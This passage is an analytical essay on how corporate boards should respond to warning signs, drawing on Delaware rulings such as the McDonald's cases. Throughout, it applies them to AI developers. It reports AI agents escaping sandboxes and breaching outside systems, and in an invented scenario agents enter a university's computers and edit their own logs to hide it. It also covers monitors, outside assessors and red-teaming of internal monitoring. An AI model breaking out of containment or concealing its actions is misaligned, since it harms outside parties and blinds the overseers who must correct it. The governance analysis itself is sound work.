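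The way managers describe a near miss affects what people do about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Sandman reads the research less hopefully, and writes that stressing luck only brings people back to the caution they would have shown if they had not heard of the near miss. Directors can still ask managers what stopped the harm. In OpenAI's case, responders found the early July intruder because the agents had overloaded a service until it crashed, and no control had been designed to work that way.

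### Hindsight makes signals look clearer

A sceptic could object that the comparison is unfair to directors. We know about these cases because something went wrong, and after a disaster almost any earlier report on the same subject looks like a warning. Sandman asks whether a tank that exploded had more near misses than the tanks that didn't explode. If it hadn't, its near misses were no reason to single it out.

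The objection is sound. The table contains no company that received a detailed complaint, ignored it and came to no harm, though there must be many. The table can still help a board compare signals, but without those cases it can't supply the false-alarm rate needed for a real likelihood ratio. Barkett and colleagues accept the same limit on their own case studies, which they use to explain how organisations drift towards failure, not how often.

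The scanning alert of June 27 at OpenAI looks important now because the same agents' methods led to a break-in two weeks later. The public doesn't know how many similar alerts the staff received that spring, or how many came to nothing. If there were five, the on-call staff had little excuse for letting the test continue, but if there were five thousand, their advice was much easier to defend and the fault lay with whoever designed a system that produced so many.

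Directors could have recognized some warnings without hindsight. The lawyer's complaint to Regions named the statute and the transactions before any regulator acted, and a director could have judged its quality on the day it arrived. Hindsight distorts the reading of specific, checkable claims least because their meaning does not depend on the outcome.

A board can also collect the missing evidence itself. If directors record each serious signal when it arrives, along with their estimate of the chance that it points to a real problem, they will have a reasonably good record of their judgment in two or three years. They may find that one team's warnings are nearly always right, or that they have been halting work over false alarms. The record would also let an outsider judge them on what they knew at the time, though a stockholder's lawyer could use it against them if they had written "60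 percent" and done nothing.

### Triggers invite evasion

A board could try to avoid biased judgment by setting fixed triggers, such as requiring an inquiry whenever seven safety staff leave in a month or an agent reaches a system outside the company. But people who know the triggers can avoid setting them off. A manager could delay one person's leaving date until the next month, or describe an agent's escape as a configuration error. A trigger can also fail without anyone trying to evade it. Once a company has spread its safety staff across its product and research teams, as OpenAI did, nobody may be able to say how many of them left.

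Companies can also move the line, as xAI did when it dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 had crossed some of them.

These are good reasons not to rely on triggers alone, but abolishing them would leave managers free to decide what the board hears. Teligent's executives had no reporting threshold to evade when they left a failed inspection out of a board presentation. Before 2019, Boeing's managers also had no threshold and reported on safety at their own discretion. With a trigger, a manager who wants to hide something at least has to misdescribe it, and a false description in an incident log is easier to prove than a deliberate omission.

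Triggers work better as a minimum for what directors see. Reports of incidents that meet a trigger go to directors automatically. Directors can also read a random sample of the original reports on other incidents, chosen by somebody outside the team that wrote them, and change what they look for from one meeting to the next. They should look especially at incidents rated just below the trigger. If managers have rated twenty incidents one level too low for the board to see and none at the level above, directors should read several of the twenty.

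## What a board must do after a warning

Delaware law requires fairly little of directors who receive a warning. They must learn what the problem is, consider it in good faith, decide what to do, and check later that it was done. Two 2023 rulings on McDonald's show that even a flawed response can meet this standard, though the company's later troubles show the harm such flaws can do. A careful board would also order an inquiry that the managers involved do not control.

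### The McDonald's rulings

Stephen Easterbrook became chief executive of McDonald's in 2015 and promoted David Fairhurst, a close friend, to head of human resources. Stockholders later alleged that the two men encouraged a culture of drinking and flirting at headquarters, and that Fairhurst's department ignored complaints of sexual harassment. Restaurant workers complained to the federal agency for workplace discrimination in 2016 and 2018, and walked out in many cities in both years. In November 2018 more than thirty employees saw Fairhurst pull a woman onto his lap at a party for human resources staff.

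The first ruling concerned only Fairhurst. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Goodwin (2023), a law firm, calls this the first Delaware decision to say so expressly. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and must deal with red flags there or report them upward. Laster added that they cannot ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department, though they are liable only for bad faith. He let the claim against Fairhurst go ahead because a man who harassed employees himself had probably knowingly ignored harassment by others.

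At an AI developer, the duty to report upward would apply to a head of testing who learns that agents have escaped a sandbox. It could also apply to a sales executive who hears that those agents have broken into a customer's servers.

The second ruling, on March 1, 2023, dismissed the claims against the directors. A head of human resources who harasses staff is "the most vibrant of red flags", as Sherry (2023) quotes the court, but the directors had not ignored it. The first opinion records what they and their managers did:

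| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The audit committee took half of Fairhurst's target bonus and approved an agreement about his conduct; he signed a "last chance" letter |
| January 2019 | The general counsel reported to a board committee on the workers' complaints and strike |
| May 2019 | The full board heard about revised policies, training and outside experts |
| June 2019 | A committee held a special meeting on harassment; managers described a policy review, a hotline for franchise staff and an end to compulsory arbitration of harassment claims |
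| September 2019 | The board's risk update listed a respectful workplace as a new risk |
| October–November 2019 | The board had outside lawyers investigate Easterbrook, removed him without cause and dismissed Fairhurst for cause |

The stockholders had good grounds for criticism. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on harassment, but the audit committee kept Fairhurst in his job on the recommendation of Easterbrook, his friend. Six months later Fairhurst helped write the memo to directors on how the company was tackling harassment. The board dismissed him within a year, apparently after another incident. But Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains that criticism of the directors' efforts was not enough to show bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*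 (2023) reports that the claims against former officers, including Fairhurst, were also dismissed, though the duty that the first ruling recognised remains law.

*New McDonald's Opinion Provides Directors a Playbook for Responding to "Red Flags"* (Zalka, Pooler and Glasser, 2023) presents the second ruling as a roadmap for boards. The ruling works well as a guide to avoiding liability, but less well as a guide to finding out what is wrong, because a board can approve training, a hotline and a new policy without learning who did what.

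On October 18, 2019, the McDonald's board ordered an investigation into Easterbrook's relationship with an employee, and eight days later it decided to negotiate his exit. In July 2020 it learned of a relationship with another employee. A new investigation found a third relationship and nude photographs he had sent from his company email account, according to Claims Journal's *Delaware Court Dismisses Shareholder Suit over McDonald's Sexual Harassment Policies* (2023). McDonald's sued to recover his severance, and he gave up cash and stock worth $105 million. A thorough search of his email in 2019 might well have prevented the lawsuit.

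### The legal minimum

The second ruling lets directors choose how to respond to a warning, but they must respond. A stockholder can state a claim against a director who knew of serious misconduct and "simply brushed it off or otherwise failed to investigate", in the words of a headnote to the first McDonald's ruling. Directors may rely in good faith on an officer's account until they have reason to doubt it.

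According to a checklist for directors on Mondaq, the board should make sure it understands the problem and then consider concrete action. If it decides to do nothing more, it should record why and how far it looked into the problem. Later minutes should show that directors received follow-up reports and discussed whether further action was needed.

A board could do all this in two short meetings, using only information from managers. That is often enough, for instance when a model card is late but the test records are in order. It is a poor method when managers may have caused or hidden the problem, or when a release depends on the outcome.

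### An invented incident

On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at an AI developer writes to the chair of the board's safety committee. On February 22, she says, agents in a hacking test left their sandbox, used an exposed password to enter a university's computers and edited their own logs to hide it. A monitor raised an alert, but the head of testing closed it as a configuration error, and the tests are still running. The company plans to release the model on March 22. She attaches the alert and a page of network records.

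| Date | What the directors do |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The chair orders managers to preserve records and stop the hacking tests for three days |
| Tuesday, March 2 | The chair forbids changes to the jobs or system access of anyone on the testing team without the committee's consent; managers warn the university |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The committee picks two directors without conflicts to run the inquiry |
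| Thursday, March 4 | The two directors extend the halt until an outside expert has tested the sandbox |
| Friday, March 5 | They hire a law firm and a technical team |
| March 8–19 | The lawyers interview staff while the technical team reads the logs |
| Tuesday, March 9 | Last day to report to California, if the event counts as a critical safety incident and the company discovered it on February 22 |
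| Friday, March 12 | The full board hears an interim report and postpones the release |
| Friday, March 26 | The full board receives written findings and decides what must change before tests resume |
| Monday, June 28 | Outside testers report whether they could repeat the escape |

California's 15-day reporting deadline may apply because the agents deceived their developer about what they had done. The company need not report the deception if the lawyers conclude that it did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. They have to decide by March 9, long before the inquiry ends.

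### Records and the engineer's job

The chair first orders that records be preserved, because nobody can recover a deleted log. The order has to cover the alert system, staff messages (including those on private apps) and the exact version of the model, so that experts can rerun it. The technical team should also copy network records from a system that the AI agents could not reach. In October 2026 METR urged developers to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

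California's whistleblower rules may protect the engineer, but a lawsuit would take years, whereas the chair can give the instruction in five minutes. The instruction covers the whole testing team so that it does not identify her. Directors have a selfish reason to be careful, because other employees will watch what happens to her before they report anything themselves. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid of raising safety concerns". He is a party to that dispute, and nobody has tested his claim.

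If the engineer broke a rule to obtain the network records, protection may not excuse the breach. The directors can consider that after they know whether the records are accurate.

### People too conflicted to run it

Neither the head of testing nor anyone who approved closing the alert can run the inquiry. The chief executive should stay out of it because he has promised investors a release in March. One director discussed the alert with the head of testing in February, which makes her a witness. She should give evidence but take no part in choosing the investigators.

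The general counsel's role is harder to decide, because the person in that job knows the company's records best but probably reports to the chief executive. The directors can have the general counsel carry out the preservation order while an outside firm gives the legal advice.

The McDonald's audit committee shows how easily directors can overlook a conflict of interest. Its members could see that Fairhurst's misconduct was serious, yet they accepted a penalty his friend had proposed. They could have asked an outside lawyer to recommend a penalty instead.

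The law firm should have no other work from the company and should answer only to the two directors. The technical team needs people who can read agents' logs, which few lawyers can do. METR published guidance in July 2026 on the questions outside investigators should answer after such an incident, the access they might need and how to share the findings. The directors should let the team extend the period it examines, whereas OpenAI fixed the dates for METR's review of the Hugging Face breach.

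### Interviews, findings and a later test

The lawyers interview the engineer and the on-call staff first, then move on to more senior staff. They interview the head of testing near the end, when they have documents to ask him about. No managers sit in on the interviews. The lawyers tell each person that they represent the company rather than the interviewee, and that the company may later disclose what they say.

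The board's most useful question may be how many other alerts the team has closed as configuration errors. If the team has closed two in a year, the head of testing probably made a mistake. If it has closed forty, the technical team should read all of them, because the label may have become a way to keep tests running.

The investigators should put their findings in writing, which those in OpenAI's 2023 inquiry apparently did not do, and separate what the records prove from what they think is likely. On March 26 they present their findings and the chief executive answers questions. He then leaves while the other directors decide.

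By June the managers will have reported that the sandbox is secure. The directors should then pay someone to try to break out of it. This need not be expensive. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, which METR announced in October 2026. A single METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March.

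### Stopping work in 2026

The hardest decision in the timetable is the halt on March 1, because the chair's only evidence is one email. She stops only the hacking tests, and only for three days, which limits the disruption if the engineer is wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on a much larger scale in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of the work in which its models could run code or reach the internet (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. On August 18 it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. It later wrote that it had restarted the run on August 28. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests and some training for several weeks.

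In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and any tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Public accounts attribute these decisions to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" without making clear whether directors ordered a halt, approved one that managers proposed, or heard about it afterwards. The only delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is known to have requested came before the breach.

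Whether managers or the board stopped the dangerous work may hardly matter for a red-flags claim, since directors who know that managers have stopped it are not ignoring the danger. It matters more for safety, because managers who can stop work without the board can also restart it without the board, as OpenAI's staff did with the hacking tests in July. A board can let whoever is on duty stop work in an emergency but require its own approval to restart it.

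An outsider should be able to check whether the restart condition has been met. OpenAI's August rule for Astra came close, since work stayed paused until staff had moved it to systems that met a new security standard. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is too vague to check, because its meaning depends on whose confidence counts.

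Directors who cancel a model's launch still have to ask what staff are doing with it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety, but the model remained inside the company, and the July breach came from internal testing.

### How minutes become evidence

Delaware law lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Since March 2025 the statute has listed the records they can normally get, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. A stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to the purpose.

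Emails are not on the list, so a stockholder who wants them must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary. However, if a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include the emails the board most wants to protect.

The amendment gives formal minutes more weight, both for and against the directors. Suppose the minutes of March 12 record only that the board discussed safety. A stockholder could argue that nobody told the directors about the university, or that somebody did and they took no action. Suppose instead the minutes record that directors read the alert, asked why the head of testing had closed it, postponed the release and set a deadline of March 26. That is strong evidence of good faith, unless the minutes of March 26 omit the subject. Then the detailed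 record proves what the directors knew when they let the matter drop.

Redactions can undo much of the benefit. McDonald's gave stockholders a memo of just over one page with five passages blacked out as irrelevant, some in the middle of sentences. Laster found it hard to believe that executives had put unrelated topics into the middle of a sentence about harassment. The redactions did not affect the outcome, but he warned that in another case they might. Even before 2025, courts did not give stockholders everything they asked for. McDonald's won a trial in 2021 over a demand for records about Easterbrook's dismissal, according to *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, one of the firms that defended the company.

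These limits do not bind a state attorney general with a subpoena. They also do not help a company once a stockholder's suit survives a motion to dismiss, because the plaintiff can then demand emails and question witnesses.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside researchers work inside them. A board could use these researchers as technical experts if the terms of their access allow it.

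Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR was getting "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The terms of four of the arrangements are fairly clear from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

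| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people see roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
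| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team spends six weeks on a handful of models, including their raw reasoning; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request other redactions |

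Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

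The engineer in the invented case could not safely use such a channel, because Apollo would have to tell the company about her before discussing the alert in any depth. She needs either a direct route to the directors or an assessor she can speak to privately. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff.

Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements about access directly to the committee. OpenAI's directors will therefore learn what Transluce finds about a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, even though Transluce will tell the public nothing about such a model. The report will also be a record of what the directors knew if they fail to act.

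Anthropic excludes privileged information from what it shares with METR. When lawyers run an inquiry, much of what they write is privileged, so METR may be unable to read it even when working in the same building. The directors can avoid this problem by having the technical team write a separate factual report for METR.

These assessors study models and safeguards. Nobody has asked them to find out which manager closed an alert, and the companies choose them. A board that relied on them instead of conducting its own inquiry would leave managers' conduct unexamined.

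### What an inquiry costs

In the invented case, the release slips by at least four days, from March 22 to the board's meeting on March 26, and by weeks if the sandbox needs rebuilding. A competitor may launch first. Directors can limit the delay by making urgent decisions on partial evidence and saying openly that those decisions are provisional. After eight days, the McDonald's board made a decision that was hard to reverse. It could have suspended Easterbrook instead, left his severance undecided and kept reading his email.

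Outsiders can also leak or lose secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An AI developer's logs would be a far more attractive target on an evaluator's computers than on paper in a lawyer's office. This risk is a good reason to make the technical team work on the company's premises and equipment, but it hardly justifies keeping them out.

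Plaintiffs can use a company's written findings against it. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company published about its own models, according to the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI also called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The company will find it hard to describe the next such attack as unforeseeable. But keeping quiet is legally risky too, since the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, which the company denies.

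Directors can reduce the exposure by asking for two documents. One sets out the facts and is written on the assumption that a regulator or judge will read it. The other contains the lawyers' advice, which the company can usually keep confidential. Regions Bank could not get credit for legal advice it had redacted, so a board that hopes to rely on its response later needs a document it is willing to disclose.

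Staff may react to all this by writing less or by using disappearing messages, as some at OpenAI already have. If the first inquiry ends with a lawyer reading out an engineer's careless joke, other engineers will switch to phone calls, and the next investigators will have fewer records. The directors in the invented case could best prevent this through their treatment of the person who wrote the monitoring alert. He described what he saw, classified it as serious and was overruled. If the board states this in its findings and he still has his job in June, his colleagues will have a reason to keep writing things down.
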